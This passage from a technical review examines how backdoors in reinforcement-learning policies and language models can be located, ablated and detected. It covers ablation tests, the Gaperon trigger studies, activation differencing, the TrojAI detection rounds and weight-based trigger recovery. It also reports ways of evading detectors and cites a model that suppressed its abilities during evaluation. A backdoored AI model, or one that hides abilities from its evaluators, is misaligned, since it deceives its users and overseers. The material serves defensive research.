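Comparing actions can show that a backdoored policy behaves differently on clean inputs, but not which part of the network is responsible. In Colorful Memory, for example, the backdoored agents were faster, which could be due to either the backdoor pathway or the extra training. Switching off the pathway would help distinguish these explanations. If the agents stayed just as fast, something other than the pathway would have to explain their speed.

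### The ablation test

The test requires the weights and the trigger. The evaluator first locates the pathway by comparing activations on pairs of states that differ only in whether the trigger is complete. In Randomized LavaWorld, one state could contain the cross of lava and the other the same lava with one square moved. A neuron that responds to lava in general should respond about equally to both. Comparing the cross with an empty floor would instead pick out every neuron that detects lava.

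A neuron can respond to the trigger without affecting the action, so the evaluator also needs a causal check, such as activation patching. The evaluator runs the policy on the state without the trigger, but gives one neuron the activation it had in the triggered state. If the agent becomes more likely to walk into the lava, that neuron carries some of the trigger's signal.

Next, the evaluator switches off all the neurons found this way and checks whether the backdoor stops working on new triggered states. If it still works, the search has missed part of the pathway, and a result on clean inputs would mean little.

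*Backdoor Collapse* (2025) applies this check to attention heads in language models, the components that gather information from earlier words. Making a single head attend equally to all earlier words lowered the attack success rate by between 38.2% and 60.2%, depending on the trigger. This confirms that the heads mattered to the backdoor, but it doesn't show that they did anything for it on clean inputs.

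The evaluator can now measure the effect on clean states. If $A$ is the set of located neurons and $\pi_{-A}$ is the policy with those neurons switched off, the average effect over $N$ recorded clean states is

$$E(A) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} W(\pi, \pi_{-A}\,|\,s_i),$$

where $W$ is again the total variation distance between the action probabilities. As when comparing two policies, the evaluator should also report the largest distance, and give near-trigger states a separate figure.

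The controls are random sets with the same number of neurons from each layer as the located set. If the located set were no different from 99 such controls, it would have a one in 100 chance of producing the largest effect. The table shows how the evaluator could interpret the results for a hypothetical pathway of eight neurons in a layer of 256.

| $E$ for the pathway | $E$ for typical random sets | Interpretation |
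|---|---|---|
| 0.0004 | 0.02 | The pathway contributes much less to clean actions than other neurons do |
| 0.0004 | 0.0004 | The network can lose almost any eight neurons, so the pathway's low figure is not distinctive |
| 0.05 | 0.02 | The pathway's neurons matter on clean inputs, perhaps because they did so before the attack |

In the last case, an evaluator who has the original policy can switch off the same neurons in it. If the actions change in the same states and by the same amount as in the backdoored policy, the ablation gives no sign of leakage. If the effect is much larger in the backdoored policy, the attack has probably given those neurons a new influence on actions on clean inputs.

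### Zeroing a neuron and restoring its weights

The result also depends on what replaces the neuron's activation. Zero is a natural choice for a neuron that already outputs 0 on clean inputs. But if a neuron's clean activation is always close to 5, setting it to 0 gives the later layers a combination of signals they never received in training, and the policy's action may change for that reason alone.

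Replacing the neuron's activation with its average on clean inputs avoids this problem but can hide an effect that is the same on every clean input. Suppose backdoor training raised the activation from 4 to 5 on every clean input, and this increase makes the attacker's action slightly more likely. Replacing the activation with its average of 5 would change nothing, so the evaluator would wrongly conclude that the neuron has no effect.

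Setting a neuron to 0 tests whether the pathway is inactive on clean inputs, as Lemma 1 of Vyas and colleagues assumes, while restoring the neuron's original weights shows what the network lost when the attacker overwrote them. In the toy lava network, setting the overwritten neuron B to 0 changes nothing on clean inputs, but restoring its original weights makes the agent turn away from lava again.

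If the attacker edited only a few neurons, restoring their weights recovers the original policy exactly. If the attacker fine-tuned a finished policy on poisoned data, nearly every weight will have changed. Restoring a few neurons then mixes two networks, whose parts may not work well together. The evaluator can estimate the damage from this mismatch by restoring the weights of the same number of randomly chosen neurons. If the attacker poisoned training from the start, there are no original weights to restore.

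### Redundancy, compensation and missed neurons

Ablating a neuron can have no effect on the agent's action because another neuron does the same thing. Suppose the score for moving forward is $1 - 3A - 3B$ and the score for turning is 0, where A and B are neurons that each output 1 when lava lies ahead. Forward scores −5 with both neurons working and −2 with either one switched off, so the agent turns in both cases. With both switched off, forward scores 1 and the agent walks into the lava. Testing the neurons one at a time would wrongly suggest that neither matters.

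A backdoor could likewise affect clean actions through two groups of neurons, either of which is enough by itself. The evaluator should therefore switch off groups of neurons together and check action probabilities as well as preferred actions. If the agent in this example samples its actions in the usual way, switching off one neuron raises the probability of stepping into the lava from 0.7% to 12%, though turning is still the preferred action.

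Ablating a pathway can also change the activations of other neurons, because some networks rescale each layer's activations to a fixed overall size. For example, if two neurons output 3 and 4, rescaling them to a length of 1 gives 0.6 and 0.8. Switching off the first neuron before rescaling raises the second to 1. The resulting change in action then partly reflects the second neuron's stronger signal, which could exaggerate or cancel the pathway's effect. Reusing the scaling factor from the intact run removes this source of error.

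Searching for the pathway by comparing triggered and untriggered states can completely miss the neurons responsible for leakage, because the comparison finds only neurons whose activity depends on the trigger. If backdoor training shifted a neuron's activity by the same amount in both kinds of state, the shift cancels out.

*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) describes another search method, which compares a clean language model with its backdoored version on the same triggered prompts and ranks internal features by how much their average activity differs. This method could find a shift that is the same on all inputs, but it would also find every other change the training made, including those unrelated to the backdoor.

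### Do trained backdoors have a separate pathway?

Early pruning defences for image classifiers assumed that a backdoor occupies a small group of neurons that stay inactive until the trigger appears. If this were always true, a defender could remove the neurons that clean images rarely activate and lose little accuracy.

In *UNIT*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2024) argue that advanced attacks also use hybrid neurons, which process both ordinary features and the trigger. Removing a hybrid neuron lowers accuracy on clean images, but keeping it preserves part of the backdoor. In classifiers with 11 kinds of backdoor, they selected the 1% of neurons in one layer that mattered most for triggered images. These neurons had much higher activations on 1,000 triggered images than on 1,000 clean ones. In a classifier without a backdoor, the two sets of activations overlapped.

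A neuron that activates much more strongly on the trigger than on a clean image, say 20 versus 2, may still help classify the clean image. *UNIT* therefore caps each neuron's activation instead of removing the neuron. A cap just above the highest clean activation would block much of the trigger's signal while leaving every measured clean output unchanged, so the success of such a defence isn't evidence for or against leakage.

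In reinforcement-learning policies, Ma and colleagues found signs that the backdoor and the ordinary task are partly separate. Adding a backdoor made a small number of weights in the policy network's second layer much larger. The neurons most strongly associated with the backdoor tended to have little relevance to the ordinary task.

They also compared gradients, which give the direction in which training would move the weights for a particular state. Let $g_b$ be the gradient of the loss for a triggered state and $g_s$ the gradient for a clean one. A small training step of size $\eta$ on the triggered state changes the clean state's loss by approximately

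$$-\eta\, g_s^\top g_b.$$

This is zero if the two gradients are perpendicular. In a 64-state case that Ma and colleagues present as typical, the triggered state's gradient was nearly perpendicular to the others, so training on the trigger would have had little immediate effect on clean states. But the formula describes one small step from one set of weights, and effects too small to notice in one step could add up over thousands.

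The separation also depended on the training method. When Ma and colleagues added spectral normalisation, which limits how much a layer can amplify its input, the gradients pointed in almost the same direction. They concluded that the backdoor and ordinary pathways increasingly overlapped.

Their attempts to disrupt the backdoor during training do not settle the question. Periodically resetting neurons that were dormant in the ordinary task weakened backdoors only mildly. Limiting the size of the weights while adding a backdoor to a finished agent lowered the attack success rate by an average of 17.46%, but also lowered clean performance by 20.19%. The network kept learning after each intervention and could build new pathways, whereas an ablation test switches off neurons in a finished policy and measures the immediate effect.

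### The Gaperon studies

The most detailed evidence about how a trained backdoor works comes from Gaperon, a family of language models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Their developers deliberately put harmless triggers in the training text. One three-word Latin phrase makes the models switch from English to French, and another makes them switch to German. Two 2026 studies of these models seem at first to disagree about whether the backdoor has its own pathway.

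Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, tested whether the triggers act through the attention heads that normally control the output language. They used a single backdoored model because comparing it with a clean one would mix the trigger's pathway with other effects of poisoning. They added either the real trigger or one of ten fake Latin triggers with the same number of tokens to 1,000 English passages. They then ran the model on passages with a fake trigger, replacing the output of one head at a time with that head's average output for the real trigger. For each head, they measured whether this made the first token of a French or German continuation more probable.

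To find the heads that normally control language, they repeated the procedure without triggers, replacing a head's output for English text with its average output for text in another language. They listed the ten strongest heads from each experiment and measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared heads by the number of different heads on the two lists. With $x$ shared heads, this is

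$$J = \frac{x}{20-x}.$$

The index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43 across models and languages, so three to six of the ten heads were the same. The expected index for two random lists is below 0.01. Many of the same heads also controlled Italian and Spanish, for which the models have no triggers, so the backdoor probably did not give these heads their role in choosing a language.

Lasnier and colleagues then switched off the shared heads, using randomly selected heads as controls, and measured perplexity on text with and without the trigger. Perplexity is higher when a model predicts text less well. For German, switching off the shared heads raised perplexity by roughly 0.2 to 50 more than switching off random heads, in both settings. For French, the 8- and 24-billion-parameter models showed almost no effect.

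They attribute the French result to the large amount of French in the training data, which probably gave the models several ways to produce the language. This is plausible, and switching off larger groups of heads could test it. The French result would be misleading on its own, because the patching experiment showed that several of these heads can carry the signal.

The trigger-free part of this experiment is close to the ablation test that the isolation claim requires, and it shows that the German trigger uses heads that are also important for processing clean text. But a multilingual model needs such heads with or without a backdoor. To determine whether the backdoor changed what these heads do on clean inputs, the experiment would need to compare Gaperon with a version trained without the triggers.

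Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, followed the French trigger's signal through the 32 layers of the 8-billion-parameter model. They replaced the trigger with random noise, so that the model went back to English, and then restored the activation of one component at a time. If $L$ is the average score of a set of French words minus that of a set of English words, the component's contribution is

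$$\text{Recovery} = 100\% \times \frac{L_{\text{restored}} - L_{\text{noise}}}{L_{\text{triggered}} - L_{\text{noise}}}.$$

Between layers 3 and 7, many attention heads combine the trigger's nine tokens into a signal at the text's last position. No single head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect. In the final layer, a block that processes each position separately turns the signal into higher scores for French words, with a recovery of 62%.

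Kulumba and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to distinguish natural French from English using each layer's activations. The probes classified natural French correctly at every layer, but they labelled triggered text as English through most of the middle and later layers, so the signal there did not resemble ordinary French. Even so, replacing the activations at the last position with those from the noise run, at any layer, stopped the switch to French.

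Kulumba and colleagues interpret this as a signal in a subspace perpendicular to the model's normal language direction, but their measurements make this uncertain. They calculated the language direction by averaging the differences between matching French and English sentences, and these differences pointed in a consistent direction only in the first six layers. In layers 16 to 29, there was no stable French direction for the signal to be perpendicular to. The probe results support the weaker conclusion that the signal takes a form the probes could not recognise as French.

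The experiment at the last position also does not isolate a pathway that only the backdoor uses. A language model predicts the next word from the activations at this position, so replacing all of them removes much more than the trigger's signal. Kulumba and colleagues report that this replacement can make the output incoherent.

The two studies are mostly compatible. A single attention head can carry several signals in different directions, so a trigger can share components with ordinary French but be represented differently within them. The heads that Lasnier and colleagues identified are mainly in the upper layers, and Kulumba and colleagues agree that the final layer processes the trigger's signal and natural French in the same way.

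The two papers disagree about some of the later heads. In the 8-billion-parameter model, Lasnier and colleagues found strong effects for heads in layers 27 and 30, with both the French trigger and natural French. Kulumba and colleagues found no clear positive contribution between layer 8 and the final layer except from attention in layer 17, which recovered 22% on average but varied widely between prompts. The choice of fake triggers or noise as the baseline might explain the difference. The same five researchers wrote both papers, so their agreement on other points is not independent confirmation.

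Kulumba and colleagues tested how much the baseline matters by replacing the trigger with common English words instead of noise, which had produced degenerate text in six of the ten examples they reviewed. The two baselines gave similar results in the later layers, but restoring the last position's activation at layer 3 recovered 1% of the effect with noise and 47% with common words. Someone studying a policy should therefore replace a visual trigger with something that could plausibly appear on the screen.

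The trigger has a fixed word order, but other orders also caused false activations. Four of the five switched the language at least 96% of the time, and the fifth, the fully reversed phrase, did so 70% of the time. With the nine tokens shuffled across word boundaries, only 12% of prompts favoured French.

### Comparing activations on ordinary inputs

An evaluator who has the original model can look for leakage without first locating the pathway. In activation differencing, the evaluator feeds the same clean input to the original model and the suspect model, then subtracts one set of activations from the other. Averaging the difference over many inputs reveals any constant shift, including one that a comparison of triggered and untriggered inputs would miss.

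*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to 33 language models fine-tuned, or trained further, for a narrow purpose. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six gave harmful advice, six played a game in which they hid a secret word, and one preferred cats. The models were based on seven originals with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters.

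None of these behaviours depended on a trigger, so the results show that fine-tuning can affect activations on unrelated inputs, but not that a backdoor does so when its trigger is absent.

Minder and colleagues ran each fine-tuned model and its original on 10,000 ordinary texts and averaged the difference in activations at a middle layer for each of the first five tokens. They translated the average differences into lists of related words, which were much more relevant to the fine-tuning than lists made from either model's average activations. Adding the average differences to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answered unrelated questions made its answers resemble the fine-tuning data.

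They then gave these results to an AI agent and asked it to work out what each model had learned. With up to five queries, the agent identified the general subject for 91% of the 33 models. An agent without the activation results did so for 39%, even with 50 queries. The first agent also gave a detailed and largely correct description for 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the second.

To test whether the shift affected predictions, they replaced part of the fine-tuned model's activation with the original's. Let $h_f$ and $h_o$ be the fine-tuned and original activations for an input, and let $\bar\delta$ be the average difference. The new activation is

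$$\tilde h = h_f + \frac{\bar\delta\,\bar\delta^\top}{\|\bar\delta\|^2}\,(h_o - h_f).$$

This restores the original activation along the direction of $\bar\delta$ and leaves the other components unchanged. For example, if $h_f$ is $(3, 4)$, $h_o$ is $(1, 2)$ and $\bar\delta$ points along the first axis, the result is $(1, 4)$.

In all three models that Minder and colleagues tested, the replacement worsened predictions of the fine-tuning data. It made a Qwen model and a Llama model better at predicting unrelated text, so the shift had been harming their ordinary predictions. It made a Gemma model slightly worse on unrelated text, but control directions taken from pairs of random activations had about the same effect. An evaluator could use the same method on a policy, with clean states in place of unrelated text and action probabilities in place of word predictions.

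Minder and colleagues suspect that the shift arises because all the fine-tuning examples share a subject. Mixing in unrelated, ordinary text weakened the shift considerably. Adding 4,000 such texts to 40,000 fine-tuning examples made the traces much harder to read, and with 40,000 added texts the agents no longer reliably identified even the general subject. The Llama model's traces fell to the baseline with 4,000 added texts, although the model also learned the false facts less well.

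This matters for backdoors because their training data usually includes many clean examples, which teach the model to behave normally when the trigger is absent. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, for example, ordinary instructions made up 90% of the data for the custom backdoors. Traces as strong as those in the 2025 experiments may therefore be unusual.

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tested the method on language models with real triggers. Their backdoors made a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model give a fixed reply, bring up a chosen topic, comply with harmful requests or express a negative view of one person. The researchers fed ordinary text to the backdoored and original models, and ranked words by how strongly the differences between the models pointed to them. If a word associated with the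 backdoor's behaviour ranked high, the backdoor had left a trace.

Petrowitsch and colleagues found that, on the standard versions of these backdoors, comparing output probabilities on ordinary text worked as well as any other method they tried. The backdoors therefore had measurable effects without their triggers. When the researchers penalised such effects during training, the relevant words fell far down the rankings based on outputs and activations, but the best weight-based method was mostly unaffected. A backdoor can be present in the weights even when its traces on ordinary text are too weak for the output and activation methods to detect.

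Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a control model for each backdoor on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. The controls showed that two apparent detections were false. In one, a method seemed to have found the trigger, but the trigger ranked equally high in the control model, so seeing the phrase during training was enough to produce that rank.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* presents a method for evaluators who do not have the exact original model. It trains a public model to reproduce the suspected model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts, then looks for new prompts on which the two still differ. In eight backdoored models, the average score was 7 to 205 standard deviations above the harmless-prompt average for triggered prompts, and 0.5 to 33 above it for near-trigger prompts.

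These scores suggest that inputs resembling the trigger often activate some of the same unusual processing, though the effect was tiny in some models. They cannot measure leakage on ordinary prompts, because the reference model learns to copy the suspected model's activations on those prompts, including any effects of the backdoor.

### Disturbing the weights on clean inputs

Neuron-perturbation tests slightly change a network's weights or activations and check whether hidden behaviour appears on clean inputs. *BAN* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents such a test for image classifiers. The test multiplies each neuron's weights and bias by numbers close to 1, chosen to cause as many errors as possible on clean images. The errors spread over many classes in a benign classifier but tend to concentrate on the attacker's class in a backdoored one, because the backdoor provides a shortcut to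 that class.

*BAN* also separates the features that help with correct classification from the rest, and uses the rest to make the backdoor's effect clearer. On a standard dataset of small photographs, it correctly identified an average of 97.22% of models as backdoored or benign across three network designs and five attacks. It flagged none of the 60 benign models.

However, passing or failing this test does not show whether the backdoor affects clean inputs in the unmodified network. A small change can activate a pathway that was previously inactive. For example, the earlier switch with four white trigger pixels outputs 0 for a clean frame with brightness 0.95 at each of those pixels. Shrinking its bias by 4%, from −3.9 to −3.744, raises that output to 0.056, more than half of what the trigger originally produced. The test would reveal this backdoor even though it had no effect on that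 frame before the change.

More recent work has used similar disturbances to find other kinds of hidden behaviour. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* cites a 2026 result in which adding noise to a language model's weights or activations brought out abilities that the model had suppressed during evaluation. Here too, the noise reveals an ability that need not affect the model's normal outputs.

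The closest evidence for policies is Ma and colleagues' measurements of loss sharpness, which is how steeply the training loss rises when the weights change. The range of sharpness values during training was 635% wider with backdoor attacks than without them. But the attacked agents trained on both triggered and clean states, so the wider range could come entirely from the triggered states.

Low sharpness does not rule out a backdoor either. A training method designed to reduce sharpness almost eliminated this sign but raised the average attack success rate in robot tasks from 0.178 to 0.326. Ma and colleagues also note that normal sharpness varies widely between tasks, which makes it hard to choose a detection threshold.

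To adapt *BAN* to policies, an evaluator could change the weights to move the action probabilities as far as possible from their usual values, then check whether one action becomes dominant. Benign policies might also fall back on a single action, such as moving forward in LavaWorld, when their weights are changed this way, so the result would be meaningful only when compared with results from several benign policies.

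### Activation studies of policies

Few studies have examined the activations of backdoored reinforcement-learning policies. In an early one, *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024) trained a benign agent and a backdoored agent in a version of LavaWorld where the trigger was a cross of lava. Both agents succeeded in about 95% of 1,000 clean episodes.

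The researchers recorded 256 neurons in 1,000 episodes with the goal in view and 1,000 with the trigger in view. Many neurons activated significantly differently in the two cases. A detector that learned the normal range of activations from clean episodes identified 92% of episodes with the trigger and wrongly flagged 3% of those without it.

Like other run-time detectors, this one detects the trigger and does not test for leakage. The difference in activations may also not come entirely from the backdoor. A goal and a cross of lava look different, so a benign agent's neurons would probably respond differently to them too.

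Comparing the two agents' activations on the clean episodes would come closer to testing for leakage, but the neurons in one network do not correspond to those in the other. Two networks that start training from different random weights can use neuron 17 for different purposes, and reordering the neurons in a hidden layer, along with their connections, leaves the policy unchanged. The evaluator would have to match neurons by their responses or compare properties that do not depend on neuron order. This problem does not arise when the attacker modified a finished policy and the original is available.

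Neither this study nor the one by Ma and colleagues switched off a located pathway on clean inputs and compared the resulting change in action probabilities with the change from random ablations. The experiment would take little compute for agents as small as those in LavaWorld, whose trigger the researchers already know. Including benign agents that had seen the cross of lava with unchanged rewards would show whether the located neurons have any effect on clean inputs that ordinary training would not produce.

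## Detecting a backdoor without the trigger or the original model

Someone who downloads a policy usually doesn't know the trigger and has no original model to compare it with, so they can't locate a backdoor's pathway and switch it off. To judge whether the policy contains a backdoor, they can compare it with other networks known to be clean or backdoored, or search for an input that makes it misbehave.

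A detector can correctly identify a backdoored network without finding any effect of the backdoor on clean inputs. Whether a successful detection is evidence of such an effect depends on what the detector found.

| What the detector finds | Example | Is this an effect on clean behaviour? |
|---|---|---|
| A trace in the weights | One row of the last layer has unusually large weights | No, because the weights may matter only when the trigger appears |
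| A trace in clean behaviour | Action probabilities on ordinary frames differ from those of honest policies | Yes, if the honest policies had comparable training |
| A trigger found by search | A patch that sends the agent into lava | No, because the agent misbehaves only when the patch is present |

If a backdoor leaves a trace in the weights, the model can be told apart from an honest one. The policy may still act like an honest one when its trigger is absent, and only a trace in its behaviour on clean inputs would show that it doesn't.

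### Training a detector on labelled models

Most of the evidence on this task comes from TrojAI, a programme that began in 2020 under IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes a series of competitions, called rounds, each with its own population of models. The organisers trained some models with backdoors and some without, then divided them into three sets. Competing teams received the training set with labels and used it to build a detector, which takes a model and returns the probability that it has a backdoor. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology kept the test set on its own servers, where teams could submit a detector about every 12 hours. The third set, the holdout, showed whether a team had tuned its detector to the test set through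 repeated submissions.

The organisers first ranked detectors by cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident mistakes, and later switched to AUC. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so a detector can have a high AUC even if its probabilities are badly wrong.

A detector that scores well on held-out models made the same way as its training models may do poorly on models made differently. Reese and colleagues tested detectors from three image-classification rounds on models from the other rounds. Several that did well in their own round did poorly in the others, although one group of teams produced detectors that transferred better with each round. Later rounds supplied fewer training models, sometimes only one clean and one backdoored, to encourage more general methods.

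### False alarms when backdoors are rare

To act on a detector's scores, a user must choose a threshold. The detection rate is the share of backdoored models that score above it, and the false-positive rate is the share of clean models that do. AUC summarises performance over all thresholds, so it does not give either rate at the chosen threshold.

Suppose the scores of clean and backdoored models follow normal distributions with the same spread, and their averages are $d$ standard deviations apart. Then

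$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt 2}\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. With the threshold set for a false-positive rate of 1%, the detection rate is $\Phi(d - 2.33)$. The table applies this to a hypothetical repository of 10,000 policies, 10 of which have backdoors.

| AUC | Backdoored policies flagged | Clean policies flagged | Share of flags that are correct | The same share if half of all policies had backdoors |
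|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 8.3 of 10 | 100 of 9,990 | 7.7% | 99% |
| 0.95 | 5.0 of 10 | 100 of 9,990 | 4.8% | 98% |
| 0.72 | 0.7 of 10 | 100 of 9,990 | 0.7% | 87% |

The last column is closer to competition conditions. For example, one team evaluated its detector on 304 clean and 290 backdoored models from two of TrojAI's object-detection rounds. Nobody knows how common backdoors are among the policies people download, but a rate near one half would be very surprising.

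A flag from the best of these detectors still raises the probability of a backdoor from 0.1% to 7.7%, which could justify a slower and more expensive test. For half of the flags to be correct with a detection rate of 90%, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.09%. Establishing a rate that low with 95% confidence would require no false alarms on about 3,300 clean models, far more models than most studies have.

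### How weight analysis works

Weight analysis classifies a network as clean or backdoored from its parameters, without running it. One TrojAI team calculated summary statistics for each layer, including the smallest, largest and average weight, the spread, several measures of overall size, and the singular values, which measure how strongly the layer amplifies different input patterns. The team then trained a standard classifier, such as a random forest, to recognize backdoored models from these statistics.

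Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, used the individual weights instead. Their method compares models with the same architecture. If the models were all fine-tuned from one public model, it first subtracts that model's weights, so that what remains is mostly the effect of fine-tuning. It then rescales each block of weights to a standard spread, selects up to 25 blocks that best separate the labelled models, and picks the 1,000 most informative weights within them. If $x$ is the resulting list of numbers, the estimated probability of a backdoor is

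$$\hat p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w^\top x+b)}},$$

where training on the labelled models sets the coefficients $w$ and the constant $b$.

This approach works poorly when each model starts from its own random weights, because neurons in the same position can have different functions in different networks. Huster and colleagues therefore tried sorting the weights within each block from smallest to largest. Sorting discards the weights' positions but makes the list independent of the order of the neurons. It raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for classifiers of handwritten digits and from 0.44 to 0.90 for classifiers of traffic signs.

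It is often unclear what a weight detector responds to. Huster and colleagues found that average weight size identified backdoors no better than chance in image classifiers from a 2022 round, although backdoored networks might be expected to have larger weights because they must react strongly to a small trigger. A random forest given the weight size of each block separately was right 64% of the time on new models. Huster and colleagues say they have no strong explanation for why these features work.

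### The reinforcement-learning rounds

TrojAI's organisers avoided the pixel patches of early Atari attacks because they were too similar to the image backdoors already in the competition. They built the grid and robot tasks that Ashcraft and colleagues also describe, and used two of them for detection rounds in 2023. The LavaWorld round had 238 labelled training models, and its trigger multiplied or shifted every number in the observation. The Randomized LavaWorld round had 222, and its trigger was the cross of lava. Each round used two network architectures.

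| Method | What it examines | AUC, LavaWorld | AUC, Randomized LavaWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight statistics | Summary numbers for each layer | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Linear classifier, unsorted | Individual weights | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Histogram network | Distributions of weights and eigenvalues | 0.98 | No score listed |
| Jacobian detector | How outputs respond to small changes at clean states | 0.99 | 0.98 |

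The weight-based methods in the first three rows show that backdoor training left recognisable traces in these policies' weights. They provide no evidence about how the policies act, because none of them involves running a policy.

The linear classifier's results are surprising because, according to Huster and colleagues, the policies started from random weights. Sorting, which should have helped, left the AUC at 1.00 in the first round and lowered it slightly in the second, from 0.89 to 0.87. One possible reason is that some positions have the same meaning in every network. For instance, the last layer always lists the actions in the same order, so the constant added to "turn left" is always in the same place. It is unknown whether the backdoor or some other difference in training changed such weights.

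The detector's second-round results also show that a high AUC doesn't guarantee reliable verdicts on individual policies. Its AUC was 0.89, so it usually ranked backdoored policies above clean ones, but its cross-entropy was 0.69, the same as if it had answered 50% for every policy.

The Jacobian detector comes closest to finding leakage in a policy, since every state it examines is clean. A Jacobian is a table of slopes. If $z_a(s)$ is the score the policy gives action $a$ in state $s$, its entries are

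$$\frac{\partial z_a(s)}{\partial s_i},$$

the rate at which the score changes as input $s_i$ changes. The team calculated these slopes at many clean states, along with the corresponding slopes for the network's estimate of future reward. They added a measure of how evenly the policy spread its probability over the actions, and trained a classifier on all of it. In an example that Reese and colleagues show, lava in view counted against certain actions in the benign agent, but no such negative influence appeared in the backdoored one.

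Two policies can have different slopes at clean states and still choose the same actions there. The functions $x$ and $x + \sin(\pi x)$ are equal at every whole number, but the first has a slope of 1 there and the second has a slope of $1+\pi$ or $1-\pi$. LavaWorld's observations consist of whole numbers, so two policies with different slopes could agree in the same way on every observation that occurs in the game. Some of the slopes also describe the estimate of future reward, which helps during training but does not choose actions afterwards.

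The measure of how evenly the policy spreads probability across its actions describes clean behaviour directly, but the published scores combine it with the slopes, so they do not show how well it works alone. Training a detector only on action probabilities at the same clean states would show whether the backdoor leaks into clean behaviour.

The Jacobian detector reached an AUC of 0.98 on Randomized LavaWorld without being retuned for the new game, which had a different kind of trigger, so it is unlikely to have learned the signature of one particular trigger. In both games, however, backdoor training rewarded the agent for entering lava, so the detector may have learned to recognise an altered response to lava. A backdoor that made the agent spin on the spot might not alter that response.

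### Why weight analysis weakened on larger models

Weight analysis did much worse in some other rounds. In an object-detection round from early 2023, the summary statistics had an AUC of 0.75 and the unsorted linear classifier had 0.52. When Reese and colleagues compared models of different sizes with the same data and type of trigger, detection was less accurate for larger models.

If a backdoor changes a fixed number of weights by a fixed amount, it is harder to detect from a layer's average weight when the layer is larger. Suppose a backdoor raises 100 of a layer's $N$ weights by $5\sigma$ each, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of a single weight, and a detector looks only at the average. If the weights vary independently, the average has a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt N$ across models. The backdoor shifts the average by $500\sigma/N$, which is $500/\sqrt N$ times that standard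 deviation. With 10,000 weights, the shift is five standard deviations and the AUC is almost 1. With a million weights, it is half a standard deviation and the AUC is 0.64.

Examining weights individually avoids this dilution, but some irrelevant weights will appear to detect the backdoor by chance. With 100 clean and 100 backdoored training models and a million weights unrelated to the backdoor, the best of those weights would still separate the training models with an AUC of about 0.7. A larger network therefore needs more labelled models to distinguish real traces from chance differences, and each model takes more compute to train.

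Reese and colleagues also point to spare capacity. A backdoor has little room in a network that needs nearly all its parameters for its task, so its traces stand out. If the network is much larger than its task requires, the changes can spread thinly among parameters that hardly matter. Vyas's thesis also used spare capacity to explain why an attacker can take over a neuron without reducing clean performance. If both explanations are right, the backdoors that do least damage to clean behaviour will often be the hardest to find in the weights.

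### Reading a trigger from fine-tuned weights

A newer method is meant to identify the trigger itself. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, studied small language models that learned to answer questions about capital cities. When the prompt contained the trigger, a backdoored model would agree with any wrong answer the user suggested. Khilar assumes the auditor has the public base model from which the suspect was fine-tuned and a few clean models fine-tuned from the same base, which makes the task easier than it is for a user with only a single unknown policy. The method needs no examples of backdoored models.

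The method subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect's, then measures how strongly the difference in the early layers acts on each token in the vocabulary. Used alone, this measurement mostly reflects the base model. Two unrelated clean models ranked the tokens so similarly that the correlation was 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score $q_v$ with its average $\mu_v$ and standard deviation $\sigma_v$ among the clean models:

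$$z_v = \frac{q_v - \mu_v}{\sigma_v}.$$

After discarding punctuation and short fragments, the method reports the token with the highest $z_v$. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it picked "ledger" from a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens.

Khilar fixed the procedure in writing before creating the backdoors used to test it. In SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, the top token belonged to the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors. Khilar excluded a third model, which gave similar results, because it had learned the question-answering task poorly. The tests also included decoys, which were phrases that shared some of the trigger's words but appeared in training with honest answers. A method that only detected unusual phrases would sometimes have picked a decoy.

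Two kinds of deliberate evasion defeated the method. In one set of 16 models, it never recovered the trigger, even though the backdoor worked every time in at least eight of them. In the other case, an attacker who knew the statistic trained against it and reduced recovery to zero without lowering clean accuracy or attack success.

This trace provides little evidence about clean behaviour, since the method never runs the suspect model. It may not be part of the backdoor's mechanism either. When Khilar restored all the weights the method reads to their original values, the backdoor still succeeded 97% of the time.

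### Detectors that recognise the training recipe

Khilar also found that ordinary differences in training can look like a backdoor. An earlier version of the statistic wrongly flagged two of six clean models whose training recipe differed from the reference models'. Rescaling each model's total change in weights to a typical size removed both false alarms and still detected every backdoor. This correction is sensible, but zero false alarms among six models is consistent with a true false-alarm rate as high as 39%.

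The same problem can inflate a competition score. In the LavaWorld study by Ashcraft and colleagues, backdoored agents had to pass a test on triggered episodes as well as the test on clean ones, so they would tend to train for longer. If the two groups' average training times differed by two standard deviations, a detector that responded only to training time would have an AUC of 0.92.

Testing this detector on held-out models would not expose the mistake, because the backdoored models among them would also have trained longer. The detector would fail only on a clean policy with unusually long training or a backdoored one with unusually short training. The published AUCs for the reinforcement-learning rounds do not show how much of the detectors' success came from such differences.

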